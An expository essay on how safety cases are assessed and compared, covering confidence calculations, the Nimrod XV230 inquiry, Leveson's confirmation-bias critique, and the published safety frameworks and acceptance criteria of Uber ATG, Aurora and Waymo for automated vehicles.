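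Anticipating the objection that a sensible analyst would choose better weights, Graydon and Holloway kept to the weights and rules in the published examples, because the techniques' inventors gave little other guidance on choosing them. They also point out that few of the proposals include a decision rule. Without one, a reader told that confidence is 80% doesn't know whether that is ample or far too little to put the system into service. They conclude that nobody should rely on such a figure to release a critical system without much better evidence that the figure is trustworthy, and this seems right.

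Bloomfield and Rushby's new method addresses some of these problems. They calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check and a search for defeaters, and the formula depends on why several claims support another. For example, testing and automatic code analysis may both look for the same kinds of fault. If each misses 10% of faults, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both methods miss the same faults. Multiplying confidence would not account for this, because it treats the second method as one more thing that could be wrong.

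Bloomfield and Rushby report that the method is immune to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but it still starts from assessors' personal estimates. Graydon and Holloway also wanted proof that different people applying a technique to the same argument would get similar answers. Until someone provides that proof, it is probably safest to use the figures only to find the parts of an argument where more evidence would make the most difference, a use Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest.

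### Judging against an open requirement

The assessor's task also depends on what the standard specifies. If an assessor using UL 4600 discovers that the van's developer never reviewed its safety indicators after a software update, they can cite a numbered prompt element in a one-sentence finding. The developer then has to do the review or justify not doing it.

Suppose instead that the standard asks only for a compelling argument, and the assessor thinks that 60 braking tests are too few. No clause requires more tests, so the assessor has to name a condition that the tests missed, such as worn tyres on wet leaves, explain how it could push the van's stopping distance past 14 metres, and persuade the developer that this matters in the district. The assessor now has to show that the case is insufficient, even though the developer is supposed to show that the van is safe and the assessor usually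 has less time and knows less about the van.

Another assessor, who knows the brake supplier's record, might accept the 60 tests, since 60 stops without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 stop in 20 would be too long. A colleague who wants the tests alone to rule out 1 failure in 1,000 would ask for about 3,000 stops. Neither has made an identifiable mistake. Inge and colleagues complained that flexible requirements are ambiguous for the people who write safety cases, and they are ambiguous for assessors too.

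Other considerations affect the assessor's decision. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* lists the novelty of the argument, the experience of the people involved, and the scale of the system and its safety case. All three are reasonable concerns, but assessors often don't state them in their reports. An assessor might therefore keep asking a new company for more tests when the real worry is that its engineers have never built a vehicle.

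The Ministry's aircraft manual deals with this by standardising the questions reviewers ask. It prescribes no technique and deliberately offers no template. Reviewers ask, for example, which risk controls are weak and why the remaining risk is tolerable, which can't be answered by ticking a box. Two assessors with the same questions will at least examine the same issues, although they may still disagree about what they find. The manual also repeats Kelly's warning that organisations train people to write safety cases but neglect the skill of criticising them.

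### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and collected in a bay beside a fuel tank, where it touched a very hot air duct. The danger had built up slowly. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

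The Ministry of Defence had required a safety case for such aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work and the Ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Ministry's aircraft manual describes how the resulting safety case differed from the real aircraft.

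| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
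| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | There were 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
| No mention of the risk from a fuel valve just ahead of the bay | Fuel from the valve could run back along the fuselage and get inside, as earlier flights had shown |

A mechanic could have corrected most of this table in an afternoon. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

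The review's executive summary, reproduced in the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, also describes gaps that a reader could have found without any knowledge of aircraft. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

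The project team had given the work to a fairly junior person. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully, signed the work off, and later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. When a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody treated it as a warning, though Haddon-Cave thought they should have. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and that XV230 would not have been lost.

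He blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This repeats the argument from a mileage record and has the same weakness, because the aircraft had changed since 1969. By 2006 it had new equipment around the duct, it was ageing, and the RAF was flying it harder.

Haddon-Cave's speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), listed a dozen failings of military safety cases in general. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote huge documents, trivial hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He acknowledged that little of this was new. Lord Cullen had heard much the same at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that audits "tended to chase paper trails".

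Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the Ministry to keep them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, giving front-line staff a major role and bringing the work back in-house. In an earlier speech, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary of England and Wales), he said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. Under the Ministry's 2024 procedure, however, contractors still often write the safety case.

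### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks that the method itself causes problems, as does careless use of it. Hawkins calls her probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) sets out her objections. Other specialists most often discuss her argument about confirmation bias, which has three premises and a conclusion. Its critics dispute different parts of it.

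People who set out to show that something is true tend to notice and collect whatever supports it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Hardly anyone in the field denies this. Rushby considers countering this bias one of the two central problems in evaluating a safety case. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is impossible or extremely difficult to write a safety case entirely free of it.

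The next premise is that a safety case gives its author this kind of task, because the author has to argue that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave agreed, and called many military cases self-fulfilling prophecies. One reply is to change the claim. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York advised people writing military cases to argue that "the risks are controlled", and to mark where they are not. A bolder version would have engineers try to support a negative claim, such as "this van will hit a pedestrian". The developer could launch the van only after serious attempts had failed. Engineers would then be biased towards finding the van dangerous, which is a safer error, but an assessor would still have to judge how serious the attempts were.

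Developers can also search for defeaters deliberately, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend, and keep each one in the case with its answer. This works best if the people searching did not write the argument and lose nothing by finding a flaw. One technique that Graydon and Holloway reviewed requires reviewers to score both how sufficient and how insufficient the evidence is. Its inventors believed that this reduced the bias, but they based that belief only on "preliminary experience".

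Leveson's third premise, as paraphrased, is that a regulator who reads a safety case slips into the same mindset as the people who wrote it, although the job calls for an adversary. Ladkin (2014) answered this paraphrase in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. He asked why, if so, the engineers who check designs for American civil aviation don't suffer from the same bias "in spades", since they also read material from companies that want approval. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and had seen no systematic bias.

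These are personal impressions, but they show that one-sided submissions are not unique to safety cases. The Nimrod case is also weak support for this premise, because QinetiQ's staff can't have absorbed BAE's way of thinking from reports they hadn't read. Independent review failed there at the most basic level, and a prescriptive standard would not have helped if nobody had read the documents it required.

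Leveson concludes from these premises that regulators who use safety cases will wrongly accept a system as safe more often than regulators who require specific measures and check them off. Another message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) concedes that this may be true of the American oil industry, but disputes that confirmation bias is the reason. Leveson's conclusion compares two kinds of regulation, but the premises describe only one. Inspectors who check prescribed measures can also miss things by looking only for what is on the list, and the Piper Alpha fire happened under a prescriptive regime. Leveson has identified a real weakness in how people write safety cases, but we would need accident rates and error rates, not psychology alone, to tell whether prescriptive regulation does better.

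### How well reviewers do

Experiments on reviewers are scarce. Graydon and Holloway describe one by Cyra and Górski, who asked 31 master's students to rate how strongly the premises of short arguments supported their conclusions. The students worked in three groups, each with a different kind of argument step, and later rated the same steps again. On a five-point scale, their second ratings typically differed from their first by between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. One person can therefore easily move from, say, high confidence to very high on rereading the same argument. Cyra and Górski also compared the students' ratings with the results of their own technique for calculating confidence, and these typically differed by a similar amount, between 0.66 and 1.10 points. Two people would presumably differ at least as much as one person does between readings, but neither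 comparison measured that, and experienced assessors might be more consistent.

Nair and colleagues presented a technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but nobody measured whether the technique improved their assessments.

Reviewers have more guidance on what to look for. Greenwell's 2006 work gives them known fallacies to check for, and Kelly describes a common trap in which a diagram uses the hazard log as evidence that the developer has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards. For the Nimrod, that evidence would have been a log with 40% of its hazards still open. However, these lists of mistakes don't show how many a typical reviewer catches.

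Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers in November 2025. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from those rules, and gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) assurance cases from health care, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models reported some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist and wrote comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

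Developers have since released far more capable models, so the ranking is out of date. The choice of measures matters more, because a review can be coherent and informative and still miss a fault that could kill people. A better trial would plant known faults in a safety case and count how many each model and each human assessor found. Even then, some faults cannot be found from the text alone. Given the whole Nimrod safety case, a model would have found the open hazards within minutes, but without drawings or photographs it could not have detected that the bay had no fire suppression.

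### Whether safety cases work

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) conclude that there is poor evidence that the method as a whole makes anything safer. The admission is notable because all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They found plausible arguments, enthusiastic practitioners and detailed anecdotes from large projects, but very little systematic research. Sujan et al. (2016) had reported a similar lack of evidence about safety cases as a tool for regulators.

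The most thorough review Habli and colleagues found was by Rinehart and others in 2017, who used published papers and interviews to identify seven claims that supporters make. These include that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer a more efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider these claims too broad to test. In 2020 Graydon proposed narrower ones, each stating that a given type of argument brings a given benefit to a given person, compared with some alternative. Habli and colleagues think this leaves out the kind of system and the setting, which may matter more than the type of argument.

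They also reject some of the criticism, such as the belief that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. But they take confirmation bias seriously, and also cost, because money a company spends on a safety case can't go to other safety work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the extreme version as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

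Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with rival methods and to explain how each is supposed to work. Writing the argument might help mainly because it forces engineers to understand their own system. If so, software that generates the argument would save time but remove that benefit. They suggest watching engineers at work before designing experiments, since no company will pay to develop the same system twice under two regimes.

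Research since 2020 has mostly added methods, such as Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas, Gohar and colleagues' defeater cards and Yu and colleagues' trial of language models, which leave open whether safety cases prevent accidents. Offshore accidents fell after Piper Alpha, which is encouraging, but safety cases were not the only change. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether systems with stronger safety cases later have fewer accidents. That would be the most direct test, but accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

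## Comparing safety evidence across projects

Even if companies published their safety cases, an assessor who read two of them and found both sound might be unable to tell which vehicle was safer. A company writes a safety case to show that one system is safe enough for one use, and it chooses measures that suit that system, not ones that allow comparison with a competitor's. But a city choosing between two driverless shuttle services needs some way to compare them, and so does an insurer that covers both.

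### Why sound safety cases may not be comparable

The top claims of two safety cases may concern different things. The developer of the driverless delivery van claims that it stops for pedestrians who step out at least 25 metres ahead. A rival might claim that its van injures fewer people than human drivers do. Even if both claims are true, the assessor wouldn't know how often the first van injures anyone or how quickly the second one stops.

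The operational design domains (ODDs) usually differ too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW assessed its Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Waymo runs driverless taxis on city streets. BMW's system should injure very few people per kilometre because it drives slowly where almost nobody walks, so its injury rate can't be used to predict how safely it would drive on Waymo's streets.

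Two vehicles with identical ODDs can also face different risks. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Waymo engineers Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), points out that rain of a certain intensity may be within the ODD in two cities, but one city may get much more of it.

Different acceptance criteria can even rank two projects in opposite orders. One van might seriously injure somebody every 10 million kilometres and another every 5 million. If the first van's developer has left out a cheap warning sound that would prevent some of those injuries, its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable. The second van passes the same test if its developer has already done everything reasonably practicable, so it has the stronger safety case even though it injures people twice as often.

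Two developers may report their evidence in different units, with one counting kilometres on public roads and the other counting simulated encounters. Outsiders also see only what each company chooses to publish. Loba and colleagues found that manufacturers' public safety reports often imply their argument without stating it. The BMW paper makes its numerical examples somewhat less realistic to explain the method more clearly, so readers cannot use those numbers to judge the car.

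### What Uber, Aurora and Waymo have published

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, announced what it called the industry's first safety case in July 2019, sixteen months after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe. According to Quartz, the top claim was that Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". A developer would have to complete and verify a series of steps under that claim. Uber let anyone borrow or modify the framework and wanted the whole industry to adopt it. Regulators could then set benchmarks, such as an acceptable failure rate, and companies would certify that they met them.

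Martyn Thomas (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected within a week that the framework "doesn't come close to the hard questions". He asked how safe is safe enough, and what evidence would show with very high confidence that a vehicle was that safe. Uber had published only its goals, and Thomas asked it to develop one of the hardest, such as cybersecurity, in enough detail for readers to see how the assurance would be sufficient.

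Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, bought Uber ATG in early 2021 and published its own framework that August. Its top claim, "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", is almost word for word the same as Uber's. Five claims support it. The first three are that the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation ("proficient"), when something breaks ("fail-safe"), and during foreseeable misuse or unavoidable events ("resilient"). The other two are that the company resolves the safety problems it identifies ("continuously improving") and is "trustworthy". Slides by Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, show that Uber ATG had used the same five headings in 2019.

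*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives Waymo's top-level goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk". The goal covers Waymo's whole driverless taxi service, including dispatching, roadside help and the remote staff who advise the vehicles, but not test drives with a human specialist on board.

| | Waymo | Aurora | Uber ATG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim or goal | "Absence of unreasonable risk" | "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" | Its "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" |
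| Subject | A taxi service without drivers | Trucks and cars, with or without an operator on board | Self-driving vehicles in general |
| First division | Hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service | Five principles | The same five principles |
| Form | Tables of claims in ordinary language | A diagram similar to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) | A structure that Quartz likened to a checklist crossed with a decision tree |
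| What the public can see | The method and the acceptance criteria, but not the targets | The top four levels of claims, but no evidence | The goals |

Waymo treats an acceptable risk as one that isn't unreasonable, so the difference between "acceptably safe" and "absence of unreasonable risk" matters less than the evidence each company uses to support its claims. One of Aurora's claims is "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety". Aurora expects the evidence to consist of test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments, depending on the claim. One company could support this claim with an audit of its procedures and another with two years of road data, and the two diagrams would look the same.

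Even within Aurora, the same top claim covers very different arguments. The company selects the claims that apply to each kind of operation, and Aurora (2022) reports about 200 for trucks with an operator behind the wheel, almost 500 for trucks without one, and about 550 when a customer owns and runs the trucks. With an operator, Aurora has less to show about the software because a trained person can take over when it makes a mistake, so the lower count doesn't make that safety case weaker than the others.

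### Waymo's criteria without the targets

In 2025, Waymo published the twelve acceptance criteria it applies before releasing new software. Waymo (2025) said no other company had made its safety process public in such detail. Six of the criteria are enough to show how many choices another developer could make differently.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What another developer could choose differently |
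|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the vehicle does in conflicts that other people start, compared with a model driver who is unimpaired and watching | The model driver, the scenarios and the pass mark |
| Predicted collisions | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, against an adjusted human benchmark | The adjustment, and the mix of real and simulated collisions |
| Impeded progress | How often the vehicle stops improperly, slows down or gets stranded | The target rates |
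| Vulnerable road users | The vehicle's behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, mainly by qualitative analysis | Which events to analyse, and how good is good enough |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries, and how often engineers discover new ones | Which scenarios count as foreseeable |
| Risk management | Problems that remain above "very low" risk, and how quickly staff resolve them | The meaning of "very low" |

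Waymo describes what it measures but leaves out its targets, so readers can't tell how well a vehicle has to perform. Favarò and colleagues want the industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which measures to use. That order makes sense, because a target for improper stops is useless to a company that counts them differently.

Publishing the targets would not be enough to rank the projects either. Waymo's engineers don't think anyone can yet combine the risks from so many sources into a single figure, so senior staff weigh the twelve results together, and no criterion automatically outranks another. If one company's vehicle avoided collisions slightly better and a rival's vehicle got stranded on fast roads less often, the companies' managers might disagree about how many strandings were as bad as one collision.

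Waymo's approval also sets how far the fleet may drive, in which cities, and how quickly it may switch to the new software. These limits help the company control risk. Suppose two companies' fleets each cause 0.5 serious injuries per million kilometres. A fleet capped at 2 million kilometres would be expected to cause one injury, and a fleet allowed 40 million would be expected to cause 20. Both companies could reasonably call their vehicles equally safe, but a regulator might not want to treat the two decisions as equal.

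Waymo (2023) described its approach as a "measuring stick" that can be used to compare safety frameworks across the industry. The approach involves plotting which hazards each test covers. For driving behaviour, it has five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, whether the vehicle starts a conflict or responds to one, which ability is tested, whether the system is working normally, and whether the result concerns single events or totals. Waymo's collision avoidance tests, for example, cover only conflicts that someone else starts while all systems are working.

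Plotting two companies' tests this way would show whether one had never examined conflicts its own vehicle causes, but not whose vehicle has fewer collisions. Favarò and colleagues warn against judging the quality of a driving system by the quality of the argument for it.

### Three million kilometres or 10,000 simulations

A comparison of two projects can depend heavily on an assumption that neither developer has to state, as an invented example shows. Project A's vehicles have driven 3 million kilometres on public roads without seriously injuring anyone. Project B has run 10,000 simulations of hard scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a bus, and its software failed in 20 of them.

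If serious injuries happen independently and at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the probability of none in 3 million kilometres is e^(−3,000,000*r*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*r* = −ln(0.05) / 3,000,000 km ≈ 1.0 per million km

B failed in 0.2% of the simulated scenarios, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.29%. To compare this rate per scenario with A's rate per kilometre, we need to know how often such scenarios arise on the road. For now, we assume that every failure would cause a serious injury.

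| How often a hard scenario arises | B's upper limit, per million km | A's upper limit, per million km | Lower limit |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Once per 1,000 km | 2.9 | 1.0 | A |
| Once per 2,900 km | 1.0 | 1.0 | Equal |
| Once per 10,000 km | 0.29 | 1.0 | B |

B's developer could leave this frequency out of its safety case if its top claim is that the software handles 99.5% of hard scenarios. A's developer has no reason to mention it. Both cases would be sound, but readers would need the missing frequency to rank the two projects by safety.

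Estimating the frequency adds doubt of its own. Suppose B's engineers studied 50,000 kilometres of recordings and found five hard scenarios, or one per 10,000 kilometres. With only five events, the 95% upper limit is about one per 4,800 kilometres. Putting that figure into the calculation raises B's limit from 0.29 to 0.61 per million kilometres. (With two limits that could each be wrong 5% of the time, the combined figure has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%.)

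The simulator may also make the software look safer than it is, as happened in the delivery van's night-time tests. If the software fails twice as often on real streets, B's limit doubles to 1.2 and A again has the better result. The 10,000 runs can't rule this out, so B needs the same comparison with real recordings that the van's developer needed.

B's developer can also lower its failure rate without changing the vehicle. Adding 90,000 easy scenarios, all of which the software passes, would cut the rate from 0.2% to 0.02%, and someone who saw only those percentages would think the software had become ten times better. The advantage would disappear in an honest calculation, which would have to use the much higher frequency of the larger group of scenarios.

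B's calculation counts every failure as a serious injury, which favours B's rival because not every failure would cause one. If one in ten did, all of B's figures would fall by a factor of ten. However, the calculation leaves out injuries in ordinary driving, which the hard scenarios don't test.

A's figure also has the weaknesses of any mileage record, and A may have chosen easy roads. An upper limit depends on how much evidence a project has as well as on how safe its vehicles are. With the same vehicles, A's limit would be 0.1 if it had driven 30 million kilometres without a serious injury. Ranking projects by their upper limits would therefore favour large fleets, which is reasonable for someone who wants to avoid an unexpectedly high injury rate but unfair as a judgement of engineering.

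### What researchers know about evidence in practice

In 2014, Nair and colleagues reviewed the literature on safety evidence in *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification*. They classified the evidence in those papers as either information about the process, such as plans and records of staff competence, or information about the product, such as hazard analyses and test results. They also reviewed techniques for organising and assessing evidence, and concluded that the field needed more empirical studies led by industry and aimed at practitioners.

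Such a classification helps an assessor notice when a safety case consists almost entirely of process records. It doesn't help much with comparing A and B, because their kilometres and simulations are both evidence about the product. A review of published papers also couldn't show how strong the evidence in real, confidential safety cases was.

Later studies have examined material closer to real safety cases but have not compared two cases. Taguchi and Ishikawa (2021), in *Experimental Conformance Evaluation on UBER ATG Safety Case Framework with ANSI/UL 4600*, checked Uber's framework against the American standard. Such a check can find missing topics, but Uber had published no evidence to assess. Cieslik and colleagues surveyed Aurora's framework and other approaches from industry and government, but these were also methods. No developer of automated vehicles appears to have published a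 complete safety case, so researchers have had none to compare.

### Shared argument structures

One remedy is for every developer to arrange its argument the same way. Loba and colleagues derived ten requirements for such a structure, eight from published literature and two from their experience of what outside readers need. The team, which includes engineers from the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, tried the structure in a project on driverless trucks that travel between logistics centres.

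| Branch of the argument | What belongs there | What two developers could still do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Product | How features of the vehicle control each hazard | Accept different levels of remaining risk |
| Process | How the company develops and operates the vehicle, including its safety culture | Use audits of very different depth |
| Compliance | How the developer obeys the law | Sell in countries with different laws |
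| Conformance | How it follows voluntary standards | Choose different standards |
| Context | The system, its use and the company's own terms | Define "collision" or "failure" differently |
| Soundness | How the authors dealt with doubts about the argument | Search for defeaters with different energy |

The context branch would probably help comparison most. Loba and colleagues included it because outside assessors, unlike insiders, don't know what a company's terms and abbreviations mean. An assessor comparing A and B could look for the definition of a hard scenario in the same place in both cases, and would notice at once that A had none.

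Wagner and Carlan go further with the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, which provides ready-made claims as well as headings. Each developer still adapts the template to its own acceptance criteria, and Wagner and Carlan say in a footnote that what counts as unreasonable depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. Two companies could therefore fill in identical diagrams while accepting quite different numbers of injuries.

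Their template also attaches safety performance indicators to the claims, and some of these would be easier to compare than the claims. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and traffic violations, sit high in the argument and mean much the same for any vehicle. Leading indicators, such as sensor faults and failures to recognise objects, sit lower, and their meaning depends on the vehicle's design. A weekly lidar failure might be serious for a vehicle that relies on the lidar, trivial for one with three spares and irrelevant to one that uses only cameras.

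Interest in a common structure is still growing. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) proposes a universal way to divide up a self-driving vehicle's safety case, because Bloomfield and colleagues' Assurance 2.0 method doesn't provide one. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats the two standards as complementary frameworks for the same case.

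Authors may start to fill in the template instead of thinking about the vehicle, and the finished diagram would look as complete as a competitor's that took a year of hard argument. *Assurance Case Templates* (Chowdhury, 2021) addresses part of this problem with criteria for judging templates, but a good template can still have poor contents. The same risk applies to reusable arguments for general-purpose AI models.

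Waymo's engineers have a different reason to be wary of a shared structure. They built their safety case up from tests the company already used, so that it would describe what staff really do. They think a company that starts with an overall argument must then match its practices to claims that came from somewhere else. A shared structure would put every developer in that position. A sensible compromise would be to let each company write the case in its own form and add an index showing where to find the answers to a common list of questions. Assessors could then find things quickly, and no company would have to reorganise a working argument.

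### A minimum set of evidence

A shared structure helps an assessor find the evidence in a safety case, but a minimum set of evidence is needed to ensure that it is there. In 2019, Kenner listed "Inconsistent Approaches to Safety" among the industry's challenges. Six years later, Favarò and colleagues offered Waymo's twelve criteria as a possible minimum set, and noted that developers, regulators and others had still not agreed on minimum performance indicators. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has since issued a best practice on how developers support their safety cases, according to Aurora's *Guiding the Industry*. The guidance for the new UN regulation could have set minimum numbers of tests, but its drafters have so far moved away from doing so.

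A and B would be much easier to compare if each project stated how far its vehicles had driven on each type of road, how often they met certain defined scenarios, how they performed in them, and how closely the simulator matched recordings from the road. B would have to disclose the frequency that determines the ranking. A would have to search its 3 million kilometres for hard scenarios, and might find that its vehicles had met only a few dozen.

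Such a list also brings back some disadvantages of prescriptive standards. If every developer has to pass the same 1,000 scenarios, engineers will tune their software to them, and after a few years a high score will mainly reflect that tuning. Assessors could keep some scenarios secret or vary the details at random, but then two companies would no longer take exactly the same test. The list also has to suit the vehicle. A set full of pedestrians stepping off kerbs would be almost useless for assessing BMW's motorway system, and a set that suited both BMW and Waymo might be too general to be of much use to either.

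Shared criteria would be harder for small companies to meet. Waymo has more than ten years of road data and its own simulation infrastructure, so its twelve criteria reflect what a large developer can measure. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a company's size and maturity affect its criteria. A firm with four shuttles on a hospital campus could not confidently estimate a collision rate at each level of severity, although its shuttles might be safe at 15 km/h.

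### Counting injuries over distance

Comparing outcomes avoids many of these difficulties, because a serious injury is much the same event whichever technology caused it. Uber ATG saw the need early and in 2017 asked the research organisation RAND to help develop a framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles. The resulting report was RAND (2018).

A fair comparison needs the distance driven as well as the number of crashes. The crash-reporting order that NHTSA issued in 2021 required companies to report crashes but not how far their fleets had driven, so its data alone isn't enough to calculate a crash rate. Companies also have to use the same measures and units. A developer that counts injured people will report a higher figure than one that counts crashes with an injury, and a rate of 1.0 per million kilometres is the same as 1.6 per million miles.

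Even correct totals can mislead. Fleets X and Y in this invented comparison have each driven 25 million kilometres.

| | Fleet X | Fleet Y |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | 20 serious injuries in 20 million km (1.0 per million) | 6 in 5 million km (1.2 per million) |
| Motorways | 1 in 5 million km (0.2 per million) | 5 in 20 million km (0.25 per million) |
| Total | 21 in 25 million km (0.84 per million) | 11 in 25 million km (0.44 per million) |

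X has a lower rate than Y on both types of road but nearly twice Y's overall rate, because it does most of its driving in cities. Ranking the fleets by overall rate would wrongly put Y first and give X a good reason to stop driving in cities, even though it does better there than Y. Reporting by type of road solves this problem, but weather, time of day and traffic can distort the comparison in the same way, and each further division leaves fewer injuries in every group.

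The main limitation in comparing fleets is the small number of injuries. Suppose two fleets drive equal distances, and the second has five serious injuries while the first has none. If the fleets were equally safe, each injury would be equally likely to involve either one, so the chance of all five involving the second would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. That is reasonable evidence of a difference. With only two injuries, the chance of both involving the second would be 1 in 4, which is much weaker evidence. A fleet that has one serious injury every 2 million kilometres needs to drive about 10 million kilometres to record five, and by then its developer will probably have changed the software several times.

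Outcome data also arrive too late for the first decision, because someone has to approve the vehicles before they can have a record. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues expected such data to take years to give high confidence. Less serious events, such as minor collisions or hard braking, add up sooner, but a comparison based on them assumes that a vehicle with fewer of them also has fewer serious collisions. A cautious vehicle that often brakes hard might have many minor rear-end collisions but rarely hit a pedestrian.

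### One reviewer for several safety cases

An independent reviewer could compare safety cases without a shared template, using material that companies would never publish. A reviewer who read the cases for both A and B could ask how often B's scenarios arise and which roads A had used, then hold both answers to the same standard of proof.

Aurora and Waymo review their safety cases mostly internally. Aurora's Safety Review Board consists of senior leaders and executives, who can approve a safety case, attach conditions or postpone the operation. At Waymo, safety specialists who did not develop or run the tests write the case, the test owners check that it describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separation should make the specialists more willing to record doubts. But neither company's reviewers see the other's case, so "acceptably safe" at Aurora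 and "absence of unreasonable risk" at Waymo may mean different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

An outside reviewer who worked for both A and B would notice, but few people have the necessary skills, and competitors may not want to share a reviewer. The public would also have to take the reviewer's word, because the evidence would stay confidential. If A and B each hired their own reviewer, much of the benefit would be lost, since competent assessors can disagree about the same evidence. Experience with one company could also influence a reviewer's view of the next. A reviewer who had just spent a year with Waymo's simulator might consider a rival's plain track tests primitive, even if those tests suited a slow shuttle better.

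### Judging each case on its own merits

Many specialists would not want to rank safety cases at all. The proposed UN guidance reflects this view, since an assessor would judge each case on its own merits. The view has considerable merit, because a regulator has to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. Knowing which of two vehicles is safer doesn't settle that, since both may be safe enough to allow on the road, or neither may be.

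Ranking would also change what companies write. Waymo's tables include a column for the limitations of each argument and another for counter-arguments and why the authors rejected them. Both columns help an honest assessor. If cases were ranked, though, competitors could use these columns against the company, and the company that had searched hardest for problems could end up with the worst-looking case. Developers with legal and marketing advice would soon learn to keep both columns short.

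A ranking would also discourage developers from taking on difficult conditions, because they could rise in it by excluding rain, schools or night driving from their ODDs. A city may need a service that covers all three, and a judgement that a vehicle is safe enough for a difficult district is more useful to that city than proof that another is extremely safe on an empty road.

But an authority that judges each case separately still has to compare them. If it accepts A's 3 million kilometres and rejects B's simulations, it has to be able to explain why, or B can fairly complain of unequal treatment. It must at least tolerate the same amount of doubt in each case. A buyer needs a fuller comparison, because a city with two acceptable bids has to choose one, and it would be strange to ignore safety when choosing.

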